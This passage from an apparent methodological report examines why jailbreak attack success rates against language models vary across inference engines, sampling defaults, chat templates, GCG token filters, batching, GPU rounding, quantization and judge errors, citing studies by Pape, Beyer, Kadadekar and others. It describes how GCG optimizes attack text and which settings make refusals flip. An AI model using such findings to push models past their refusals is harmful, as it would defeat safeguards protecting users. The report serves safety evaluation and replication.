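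The other setting was a repetition penalty of 1.1, which Ollama applied by default. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have appeared recently, usually by dividing a positive score by the penalty. A score of 20 becomes 18.2, which is below the 19 of a token that has not appeared recently, so the penalty can change the answer even under greedy decoding. It is a poor setting for mathematics because solutions have to repeat the same numbers many times. Switching it off raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 11.7 points and Llama's by 1.7, but did not change Qwen3 4B's.

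For DeepSeek, these two settings seem to explain nearly all of the 16.6-point difference. With the penalty off but the extra start token still present, Ollama scored 73.5%, the same as LMDeploy with its extra start token. Without the token, LMDeploy scored 78.2%, the same as llama.cpp and SGLang.

The penalty's documented default has also changed, from 1.1 in an older copy of Ollama's documentation to 1.0, which means no penalty, in the current *Modelfile Reference*. Someone who repeats an old experiment with the same commands and a new version of Ollama may therefore be testing a different configuration.

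### Caching, recorded operations and ties

Smaller differences remain after an evaluator matches all the settings, because engines save time in different ways. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly.

Prefix caching is one source of such differences. If a new prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one, the engine reuses the stored results for that part and processes only the rest. This splits the calculation differently, which can change the rounding. CUDA graphs, which record a series of GPU operations and replay them as a unit, can also change the rounding.

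Tied scores are a third source of differences between the engines. FP16 has few digits, so two tokens can get exactly the same score. PyTorch, the library that Transformers runs on, then picks the token with the lower number in the vocabulary. LMDeploy searches for the highest score with several threads, and the token it picks can depend on which thread finishes first.

The table gives the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points, over the models and engines that Pape and colleagues tested.

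| Change | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the extra start token | +4.7 to +8.3 | 0 to +4.6 |
| Turn off the repetition penalty | 0 to +11.7 | 0 to +2.0 |
| Turn off prefix caching | −1.1 to +0.5 | −1.0 to +3.5 |
| Turn off CUDA graphs | 0 to +0.2 | −1.5 to +1.5 |
| Make LMDeploy break ties like PyTorch | −0.5 to +0.1 | −3.5 to 0 |

Correcting the hidden settings never lowered accuracy, while the other changes raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. The larger swings on GPQA involve few questions, since 3.5 points is only seven questions. Some individual answers changed even where accuracy did not. Pape and colleagues also compared the engines layer by layer and found no single faulty step. Small rounding differences built up through the model and occasionally changed the top token, after which the rest of the response could be completely different.

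A run at temperature 0.7 helps to distinguish the effects of hidden settings from those of rounding. For most engines, the typical rounding difference changed a token's probability by less than about 1%. A change that small can alter which token greedy decoding picks when two are nearly tied, but it should hardly affect the average result over many randomly sampled responses.

At this temperature, DeepSeek scored 78.1% on GSM8K in Transformers, 70.4% in LMDeploy and 61.7% in Ollama. The other three engines scored between 76.5% and 77.9%. Pape and colleagues take the persistent spread as proof that the differences between engines are not an artifact of greedy decoding. That is convincing for LMDeploy and Ollama, the two engines with hidden settings. The other three were at most 1.6 points below Transformers, which the variation between seeds could explain.

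### Where the 8.9 points might come from

Pape and colleagues isolated these causes only on mathematics and science questions, so their data don't explain why the ASR on JailbreakBench varied by 8.9 points. Ollama had both hidden settings and the lowest ASR. LMDeploy also had the extra start token, but its ASR was nearly the same as SGLang's, so the token alone probably had little effect and the repetition penalty is more likely to have mattered. The penalty cannot explain why vLLM's ASR was 2.9 points higher than that of Transformers, since they found no unusual setting in vLLM. Rounding is the obvious candidate for that difference.

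The results for DeepSeek varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.3 points. This is only limited reassurance, because running a new seed under greedy decoding mostly repeats the same calculation. Some of the remaining variation may come from the judge. On GSM8K, GPQA and the programming benchmark, where a program can check the answers, most configurations gave identical scores for all 12 seeds. On the fourth benchmark, SimpleQA, where a language model usually grades the answers, every configuration varied a little.

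Because the seeds agree, the gap would probably recur if someone reran the same requests in the same engines. But this agreement doesn't measure the uncertainty from having only 100 requests. If the two results were independent, a 95% interval for the gap between vLLM and Ollama would run from about −5 to 23 points.

A paired comparison could be more precise, depending on how often the two engines disagreed. If they disagreed on only nine requests, all in the same direction, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.004. If they disagreed on 27, split 18 to 9, the p-value would be 0.12. The second case is plausible, given that Ollama and Transformers disagreed on 27% of DeepSeek's answers to GSM8K. The 8.9-point gap in vulnerability to attack is also the largest among the 15 possible pairs of the six engines, not the result for a single pair chosen in advance.

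Rounding alone could produce a spread of this size. A reasoning model writes so much text that the responses from two engines can diverge early, and each engine then in effect gives a fresh response to the same request. If every engine had the same per-request success probabilities p, with an average p(1 − p) of 0.08 as in the earlier worked case on sample size, the ASRs would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, close to the measured 2.9. The highest of six ASRs would on average be about 7 points above the lowest. The data are therefore consistent with no engine making DeepSeek systematically safer, though they don't prove it.

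An evaluator could test this with fairly little compute by drawing 20 responses to each of the 100 requests in each engine, at a temperature above zero. With the same assumed variance, the difference between two engines on these requests would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. A gap caused by a hidden setting would remain, while one caused by rounding would almost disappear.

Llama 3.1 8B's ASR stayed at 2% across engines, even though Ollama's hidden settings lowered the same model's GSM8K accuracy by 10 points. The settings evidently weren't enough to overturn its refusals, probably because Llama refused most of these requests by too wide a margin for a small change in the scores to matter. A stronger attack could bring many requests closer to the boundary between refusal and compliance, and Llama's ASR might then depend on the engine as well.

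Pape and colleagues call the choice of engine a previously unrecognized security variable. Their results support naming the engine in every study and comparing attacks on the same engine, but they are too limited to justify recommending any engine as safer. The five engines are also a small sample of the 200, including hosted services, that Pape and colleagues counted in January 2026.

### Default sampling settings

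Pape and colleagues set the temperature to zero. An evaluator who doesn't choose sampling settings gets different defaults from each engine. The table below takes llama.cpp's defaults from the help text in Debian's *llama-server* manual page, Ollama's from its current documentation, and vLLM's from nm-vllm's *Sampling Parameters*, which documents an older variant of the engine. The documentation for VLLM, a wrapper for using vLLM from another programming language, lists the same default temperature, truncation and penalty as nm-vllm's.

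| | llama.cpp | Ollama | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Top-k | 40 | 40 | off |
| Top-p | 0.95 | 0.9 | off |
| Min-p | 0.05 | off | off |
| Repetition penalty | off | off | off |
| Response limit | none | none | 16 tokens |

Min-p is another truncation rule. It removes every token whose probability is below a given fraction of the most likely token's probability, here 5%.

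In the two-token example, where the refusal leads by 3 points, vLLM's defaults would give the compliant opening a probability of 4.7%, while the defaults of llama.cpp and Ollama would remove that opening. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 99% in vLLM and zero in the other two. Real requests are less clear-cut, but defaults like these could still produce a large gap in ASR@N between two studies that both report "default settings".

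The limit on response length can matter just as much. Sixteen tokens leave room for a refusal or a promise to help but little actual help, so whether the response counts as a successful jailbreak would depend heavily on the kind of judge.

Ollama's documentation also gives a default context window of 2,048 tokens. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account, including the prompt and the response. A long attack prompt or chain of reasoning may not fit, which leaves the model with only part of it. By default, llama.cpp uses the window size stored with the model.

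Reading the documentation is not always enough to find out the defaults. The 2025 copy of the llama.cpp README gives a top-p of 0.9 and no repetition penalty in its list of command-line options, but a top-p of 0.95 and a repetition penalty of 1.1 in its description of server requests.

Some engines can also take their defaults from a configuration file that comes with the model, as Modular's *SamplingParamsGenerationConfigDefaults* describes. Two models in the same engine may then run at different temperatures even if the evaluator changes no settings. Setting every value explicitly avoids these problems. Greedy decoding avoids only some of them. Truncation never removes the highest-scoring token, but a repetition penalty can change which token scores highest.

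### Temperature before or after truncation

Two engines with the same temperature and top-p settings can still sample differently if they apply those settings in a different order. By default, llama.cpp applies penalties first, then top-k, top-p, min-p and temperature. *Sampling parameters*, a documentation page for the engine mistral.rs, describes almost the reverse order: temperature, top-k, top-p or min-p, then penalties.

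In the two-token example, the order in which the engine applies temperature and top-p can change the chance of a compliant opening from 18% to 0%. Suppose the refusal is again 3 points ahead, with a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.9. If the engine applies the temperature first, the refusal has a probability of only 82%, so top-p keeps both tokens and the compliant opening has an 18% chance. If the engine applies top-p first, it uses the probabilities at temperature 1, where the refusal has more than 95%. Top-p then removes the compliant opening, and no temperature can bring it back.

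At low temperatures the effect reverses. Suppose the refusal leads by only 2 points and the temperature is 0.5:

| | Lead of 3 points, T = 2 | Lead of 2 points, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 18% | 0% |
| Truncation first | 0% | 1.8% |

If the refusal token's logit is 2 points higher than the alternative's, the refusal has an 88% probability at temperature 1, so an engine that applies top-p first keeps both tokens. An engine that applies the temperature first raises the refusal's probability to 98%, and top-p then removes the alternative.

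The order in which an engine applies temperature and truncation makes no difference at temperature 1. It also makes no difference if top-k is the only truncation rule, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. Otherwise, the order can affect any experiment that varies the temperature. With llama.cpp's default truncation, the sampler can only choose among tokens that were already fairly likely at temperature 1, even when the temperature is very high. The same study might therefore find that temperature hardly matters in llama.cpp with these settings but has a large effect in mistral.rs.

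Naming the engine may not be enough to establish the sampler order either, because llama.cpp users can change it with a single option and Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* gives the values but not the order. A replicator trying to match a published ASR@N at a high temperature should ask the original team for the order or, if the original experiment can be repeated, turn off top-p and min-p in both runs.

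### Chat templates and token filters

The software around the engine can matter as much as the engine. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on the first 100 HarmBench requests, changing small details of the setup in ways a researcher might reasonably choose. GCG improves its attack text step by step, and they counted a request as a success if the text from any of the 250 steps worked.

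| Chat template | Token filter | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by Meta | strict | 77% |
| Hugging Face default | strict | 85% |
| Recommended by Meta | from the nanoGCG software | 78% |
| Recommended by Meta | also allows non-ASCII characters | 73% |
| Without a system prompt | strict | 47% |

The token filter is needed because GCG changes tokens directly and can produce sequences that typed text never would. For example, when the full prompt is tokenized, the tokenizer may merge the last characters of the attack text with the characters that follow. The nanoGCG filter misses such cases because it checks the attack text without the text that follows it. It also lets through some control tokens that a user could not normally enter.

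Filters matter when an attack moves between engines. If one team tests the attack as a list of tokens and another sends it as text, the model may receive different inputs. Beyer and colleagues recommend storing the attack throughout the search as text that a user could send.

Only the system prompt had an effect clearly larger than chance. Leaving it out lowered the ASR by 30 points, and even an unpaired 95% interval runs from about 17 to 43 points. The two chat templates differed by 8 points, with an interval of about −3 to 19. The filters changed the ASR by only 1 and 4 points. GCG's search is also partly random, so a second run with identical settings would not give exactly the same ASR. Pairing the results by request and repeating the search would show whether the chat template affects the ASR.

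For these results, GCG searched for a new attack text under each setup, so a change in setup could affect how easily GCG found a working attack, how the model responded to it, or both. The results are therefore not directly comparable with those of Pape and colleagues, who changed the engine that ran the model.

### A missing whitespace token

An error can also affect only the search. GCG searches for text that makes the model more likely to begin its response with a chosen opening, such as a promise to help. Llama 2 starts every response with a whitespace token before the first word. The tokenizer doesn't add this token to the chosen opening, even with the correct chat template, so the researcher has to add it by hand.

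If the whitespace token is missing, the first word of the chosen opening is one position too early. GCG then has to make the model skip a token that it almost always produces, which is much harder than changing an ordinary word. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG both ways on 100 HarmBench requests. After 250 steps, the ASR was 91% with the whitespace token and 63% without it.

A 28-point gap is too large to be chance at this sample size, and this bias makes the model look safer than it is. The AdvBench and HarmBench papers report success rates of 56% and 31.8% for GCG on Llama 2. An error like this could by itself produce a gap that large, although there is no evidence that it affected either result.

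The error is hard to notice because the attack still works on most requests and the software usually strips the whitespace from the displayed response. Beyer and colleagues advise comparing the chosen opening token by token with a real response from the model before running the attack.

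## Experiments on batching, hardware and numerical precision

A model can answer the same request differently at temperature 0, even with the same engine and settings, because batch size and GPU type affect how calculations are rounded. Quantization usually changes the calculations much more, because it replaces the model's weights with less precise ones.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

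Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, which round coarsely. In the common BF16 format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, where the total depends on the order. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and so does the result of then adding 0.0027. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same total because its numbers are about 65,000 times closer together. FP16, the format that Pape and colleagues used to compare engines, is eight times finer than BF16.

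A model calculates each token score through many layers of sums, often with thousands of terms per sum, so adding the terms in a different order usually changes the score a little.

### How batches and GPUs change the order

A GPU contains many cores that work in parallel, and a program called a kernel divides each calculation among them. With a large batch, the kernel can give every core complete sums to compute. A small batch has too few sums to keep all the cores busy, so a fast kernel splits each sum into parts, computes the parts on different cores and combines the results. The batch size therefore affects the order of addition, and with it the result for each request, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains.

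GPU types differ in their number of cores and in their instructions for multiplying blocks of numbers, so kernels also split the work differently across them. Spreading one model over several GPUs adds another round of partial sums.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to which parallel thread finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for text generation. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results every time, and the usual operations in a forward pass don't depend on which core finishes first. On this account, a server gives the same answers when it processes the same batches, but a user sees variation because other people's requests change the batch size. The lab's explanation seems better, though timing can still matter elsewhere, such as in how LMDeploy breaks ties between tokens.

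Repeating a run may not reveal that the results depend on batch size. If the engine forms the same batches each time, the results can match exactly on one machine and still change when another team uses a different batch size.

### From a rounding difference to a different answer

Under greedy decoding, a rounding difference changes the chosen token only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two responses continued from different words.

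Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3 235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. Both are correct, so the text can differ without changing the verdict.

In the two-token example, a small change in one token's lead over the other changes its probability p by approximately

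change in p ≈ p × (1 − p) × change in lead

If a token's log-odds change by 0.1, its probability changes by 2.5 percentage points when it starts at 50%, by less than half a point when it starts at 4.7%, and by 0.01 points when it starts at 0.1%.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities varied with batching in four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They put each of ten general-knowledge questions into batches with randomly chosen other questions, ran it 50 times at each batch size from 2 to 16, and compared the token probabilities up to the point where the responses diverged. For about 90% of the candidate tokens, the probability varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and for about 1% it varied by 5 points. Nearly all the variation was in tokens with probabilities of roughly 20% to 80%.

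A model that is almost certain to refuse a request should therefore refuse it at any batch size, while its response to a borderline request may change. Long responses are also more likely to change, because they contain more points where the top two tokens are almost equally likely.

### Kernels that ignore the batch size

Batch-invariant kernels add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used them to repeat the Feynman test, all 1,000 responses were identical. The kernels are slower, however. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimization.

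LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's deterministic mode, which is based on this work. vLLM has a similar setting. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the results of batch-invariant kernels still depend on the GPU's architecture. The paper proposes kernels that give identical results across architectures as well.

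Such kernels make it easier to replicate a run exactly, but they don't make the measured ASR more accurate. For a borderline request, they make repeated runs return the same one of several equally valid answers.

### Batch size and refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested directly whether batching changes refusals. The paper combines four studies, all using greedy decoding, and later checks narrowed the initial finding.

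Kadadekar began by testing three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 32. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions about social bias, with ordinary capability questions as a control. When only the running conditions changed, the verdict on the same prompt flipped in 0.51% of safety cases and 0.14% of capability cases. This suggested that refusals are especially sensitive to batching.

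A reviewer then read 63 of the flagged cases and judged 17 to be genuine changes in behavior. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as cases where the model had only reworded its refusal. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated flip rate to about 0.16%. Because this estimate rests on only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.09% to 0.26% from chance alone. No second reviewer checked the judgments.

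The corrected rate is close to the uncorrected 0.14% for capability questions, so the apparent sensitivity of refusals may have come mostly from the scorer. Refusals are harder to score automatically than multiple-choice answers.

#### Fifteen models

Kadadekar next extended the test to 15 models and about 127,000 results. Safety verdicts flipped 0.94 times as often as capability verdicts, so batching did not generally affect safety more. The safety flip rate ranged from 0% to 2.39% depending on the model, and the type of safety training made no detectable difference. Verdicts flipped from compliance to refusal 159 times and from refusal to compliance 81 times.

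The best predictor of a model's flip rate was how often batching changed its text at all (correlation 0.91). Some correlation is inevitable, because a verdict is very unlikely to flip if the text stays the same. Still, comparing texts is an easy way to find models that need closer testing. The 15-model results relied on automatic pattern matching, so they probably include the kind of scoring errors the reviewer found in the smaller study.

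#### Sharing a batch with other requests

Another experiment held the batch size at eight and varied the other requests in the batch. Kadadekar found no overall effect on safety, but the test could detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected flip rate. The server's records also confirmed that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

Of the 31 flips, 28 were towards unsafe answers, which would be very unlikely if the flips were independent and equally likely in either direction. But the flips are pooled from three conditions, and a single borderline request could have flipped in more than one, so they may not be independent. The imbalance justifies a larger test, but it's too little evidence to conclude that other requests in the batch weaken refusals.

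#### Removing the effect

To test the mechanism, Kadadekar reran 55 flagged cases from the three-model study on an H100 GPU. The verdict flipped again in 22 cases with vLLM's standard kernels and in none with batch-invariant kernels, which also left the text of every response unchanged.

This is good evidence that those 22 flips came from batch-dependent rounding. It doesn't show how common flips are, because Kadadekar selected the 55 cases for having flipped before.

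The flip rate is an upper limit on the change in ASR, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. At a flip rate of 0.16%, two runs on 100 requests would differ in at least one verdict about 15% of the time, usually in just one. For the most fragile of the 15 models, batching could change the ASR by at most about 2.4 points. These figures apply to small models under greedy decoding, and Kadadekar warns against extending them to very large models or random sampling.

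### Mathematics and programming on different hardware

Yuan and colleagues measured how hardware and batch size together affect accuracy on mathematics and programming problems. They ran four models in vLLM in 12 configurations, varying the GPU type (L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, under greedy decoding. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems and MATH500 has 500 problems.

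| | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The largest figure, which the abstract describes as up to 9% variation in accuracy, is a standard deviation, so the best and worst configurations were probably closer to 30 points apart. But one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and the same model varied far less on MATH500. AIME's smaller test set alone would make the standard deviation about four times as large as on MATH500. The AIME problems are also harder, so there are probably more that the model could get either right or wrong.

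FP32 removed almost all of the variation. On MATH500, more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's responses diverged between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. FP32 roughly doubles the memory and time, so Yuan and colleagues also tested a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. This used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses diverged.

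#### Rounding under random sampling

Yuan and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both say that rounding also matters for random sampling. It changes individual responses, but the evidence that it changes average results is weak. At temperature 0.7, with 64 responses to each AIME problem, the standard deviation across six configurations was 0.2 to 0.9 points in BF16 and 0 to 0.7 points in FP32.

Random sampling alone could explain most of this. If the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.1, the standard error from 30 problems with 64 responses each is 0.7 points. If sampling is the main cause, an evaluator who already averages over many responses would lose very little by using BF16.

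#### Batches of four and a different GPU

Pape and colleagues also varied the batch size and the GPU separately on GSM8K. They left llama.cpp and Ollama out of the batching test because neither natively supports batched generation. The table shows the DeepSeek model's accuracy.

| | H100, one at a time | H100, batches of four | L40, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 78.5% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
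| SGLang | 78.2% | 78.6% | 78.9% |
| vLLM | 78.3% | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% | 74.1% | 73.3% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% | – | 78.2% |
| Ollama | 61.9% | – | 61.7% |

Batching changed accuracy by at most 0.5 points, or seven of the 1,319 problems. Moving from the H100 to the L40 changed it by at most 0.7 points for this model and at most 1 point for Llama 3.1 8B. The spread between engines was 17.2 points on the L40 and 16.6 on the H100. For these two models, the engine's hidden settings mattered much more than the GPU.

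### GPU type and attack success

None of these hardware comparisons measured an ASR on two types of GPU. Yuan and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, and Pape and colleagues used GSM8K for their L40 runs. Fu and colleagues compared four processors (Nvidia's A100, A6000 and H200 and Huawei's Ascend 910) and found that batching changed the token probabilities by almost the same amount on each. That doesn't show whether two processors give the same answers, because batching could have an equally large effect on processors that respond differently.

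The evidence that GPU type affects ASR is therefore indirect. Changing the GPU alters the rounding, much as changing the engine does once the hidden settings match. On JailbreakBench, the ASRs in the four engines without hidden settings were within 5 points of one another for the DeepSeek model and identical for Llama. Changing the GPU could plausibly shift ASR by similar amounts, a few points for a reasoning model with many borderline requests and almost nothing for a model that refuses clearly. A simple direct test would be to run the same requests in the same engine on two GPUs and compare the verdicts request by request.

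The GPU's memory can also affect the ASR. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB for its weights at 16 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits. A replicator whose GPU has too little memory may therefore have to use a quantized version of the model, which can change the ASR more than the GPU itself does.

### How quantization changes a model

A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, and a 2-bit weight only four. If the available values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2, an error of about 15%. Rounding to BF16 changes a weight by at most 0.4%. Quantization errors are also the same on every run, so drawing more responses doesn't average them out.

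Quantization methods use different techniques to limit the error they introduce. AWQ rescales the weights before rounding them, while QUIK leaves the most important ones unrounded. AQLM and QUIP# replace groups of weights with entries from a table of stored patterns. Two models described as "4-bit" can therefore behave quite differently.

#### Plain requests

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) collected 1,067 English questions that a model would probably refuse and had five linguists rate the answers of Llama 3.1 8B. The linguists rated 7.4% of the answers unsafe at 16 bits, 7.8% when the model was quantized to 4 bits with QUIK, and 13.5% when it was quantized to 2 bits with QUIP#.

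The difference between 7.4% and 7.8% is about four questions, so it could easily be chance. The increase at 2 bits is too large to be easily explained by chance, with an unpaired 95% interval of about 3.5 to 8.7 points. Text quality also got worse along with refusals at 2 bits, with gibberish and repeated text in 6.3% of answers, compared with 0.7% at 16 bits.

Kharinaev and colleagues compared more methods, with a language model judging the answers. Its judgments matched the linguists' 92% of the time. The table gives the share of answers it judged safe.

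| Method | Bits | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| QUIK | 4 | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| AWQ | 4 | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIP# | 4 | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM | 2 | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| QUIP# | 2 | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. For Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was also safer than QUIP# at 4 bits. The number of bits alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much quantization will change the ASR, and a result for one model may not apply to another.

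Later work found smaller changes at 4 and 8 bits. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested three 8-bit and two 4-bit methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, quantization changed the ASR by between −1.0 and +2.7 percentage points. The ASR rose in six combinations of model and method, fell in five and stayed the same in three, leaving out one combination that failed completely. Al Hakim et al. conclude from all their benchmarks that quantization generally reduces safety, but the HEx-PHI results on their own don't show this.

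The changes were larger in languages other than English. With the 4-bit method GPTQ, the share of safe answers from Llama fell by 4.6 points in English, 8.4 in Korean and 16.5 in Arabic. The drop may reflect more irrelevant or nonsensical answers, which were counted separately from safe ones, rather than more harmful help. GPTQ also reduced the same model's accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test from 77% to 35%, so it may have damaged the model more generally.

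The failed combination, Gemma 7B with the 8-bit quantization method SmoothQuant, produced only invalid or irrelevant text, yet the automatic classifiers gave it an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Al Hakim and colleagues noticed the problem and excluded the result. An evaluator who looked only at the ASR could have concluded that quantization had removed every safeguard.

#### Attacks optimized on the model

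Quantization can also make an attack less successful. When Beyer and colleagues ran a model in int8, an 8-bit integer format, one attack's ASR fell. According to Al Hakim and colleagues, an earlier study by Belkhiter and colleagues (2024) found that quantized models were more resistant to transferred attacks, which are developed on a different model, but more vulnerable to direct ones.

One reason for the difference is that an optimized attack depends on the exact weights. The text that a search such as GCG finds often works only by a small margin, which almost any change to the weights can destroy. By contrast, the model usually refuses a plain request by a wide margin.

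The two-token example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose refusal leads by 3 points for every plain request, while an optimized attack puts compliance ahead by 0.5 points. Quantization then shifts each lead by a random amount, averaging 1 point towards compliance with a standard deviation of 1 point. Under greedy decoding, the ASR for plain requests rises from 0% to 2.3%. The ASR of the attack falls from 100% to 93%, even though the model has become less safe on average.

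An attacker who repeats the search on the quantized model can adapt the attack text to the new weights and may recover the lost successes. But quantization can also hinder the search. GCG uses gradients to estimate how a small change in the text would affect the model's scores, and coarse rounding can make these estimates less accurate. A lower ASR on a quantized model could therefore mean that the old attack text doesn't suit the new weights, that the search worked less well, or that the model itself is harder to attack.

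To separate these explanations, an evaluator can test the original attack text on both versions of the model, run a new search on each version, and test all the resulting texts on both. This would show whether a fall in ASR comes from the texts or from the model.

### Comparing the sizes of the effects

| Change | Measure | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, three small models | Safety verdicts after manual review | 0.16% flipped |
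| Batch size, 15 models | Safety verdicts, scored automatically | 0% to 2.4% flipped |
| Batches of four instead of one | GSM8K accuracy | up to 0.5 points |
| L40 instead of H100 | GSM8K accuracy | up to 1 point |
| GPU type, GPU count and batch size together | MATH500 accuracy in BF16 | standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.6 points |
| 4-bit or 8-bit quantization, Al Hakim and colleagues | ASR on HEx-PHI | −1.0 to +2.7 points |
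| 4-bit quantization, Kharinaev and colleagues | Safe answers to plain requests | 0.2 points more to 8.6 points fewer |
| 2-bit quantization, Kharinaev and colleagues | Safe answers to plain requests | 4.0 to 14.7 points fewer |

The rows use different models and measures, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Quantization to 2 bits, or to 4 bits with a method poorly suited to the model, had a much larger effect than the batch size or the GPU. Kadadekar reports the same order of effects from related experiments and recommends testing quantization first and batching second.

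Most jailbreak studies are too small to detect even the larger effects. Without pairing results by request, a study would need about 390 requests per version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 7.4% to 13.5% unsafe answers at 2-bit precision. A study with 100 requests would usually miss it. Batching changes a single model's ASR far too little to explain a gap of 20 or 30 points between two studies, unless the model writes long chains of reasoning and the test set is very small.

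## Experiments on the judge's settings and errors

A language model used as a judge has its own temperature, prompt, inference engine and rounding errors, so anything that can change a target model's answer can also change the judge's verdict. A judge also makes consistent mistakes.

### The rate a judge reports

Two numbers describe the errors of a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false-positive rate is the share of unsuccessful responses that it wrongly counts. Every counted success is one or the other, a real success the judge caught or a failure it passed, so on average

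measured ASR = sensitivity × true ASR + false-positive rate × (1 − true ASR)

*AI Security Leaderboard* compared its automatic judge with human labels and found a false-positive rate of 2.3%. The judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, so its sensitivity was 76.4%. With these errors, a true ASR of 2% would appear as 3.8% on average, and a true ASR of 50% as 39%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the bias changes direction where the true rate equals

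false-positive rate / (false-positive rate + share of successes missed)

Here that is about 9%. The same judge exaggerates weaker attacks and understates stronger ones.

A judge's error rates can also differ between the things being compared. The leaderboard's judge missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity. If a model had a true ASR of 50% in both fields, and the judge's false-positive rate were the same in both, the measured rates would be 35% in biology and 45% in cybersecurity.

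A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still distort the comparison between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true ASR of 50% and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly, yet the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. For the first model, the judge labels 76% of successful jailbreaks and 16% of failed ones as successes. For the second, these rates are 90% and 30%.

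Hughes and colleagues checked the HarmBench classifier by hand and found that its false-positive rate varied by model. It was 1% for GPT-4o's text responses, 6% for Llama 3 8B and 43% for a model with a defense called circuit breaking. These rates are probably shares of the responses flagged as successful jailbreaks. If the classifier had instead flagged 1% of all unsuccessful responses, it would have flagged at least one response to nearly every request long before 10,000 attempts.

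#### Correcting for known errors

If an evaluator knows the judge's error rates, solving the formula for the true rate removes the bias:

true ASR = (measured ASR − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests. The correction makes the estimate less precise. Suppose a judge reports an ASR of 24% on 100 requests, and people have labeled 50 real successes and 50 failures to measure its errors, finding a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The corrected ASR is 20%, with a standard error of 8.0 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the uncorrected rate. With unlimited requests, the corrected rate's standard error would still be 5.1 points because the judge's error rates are uncertain.

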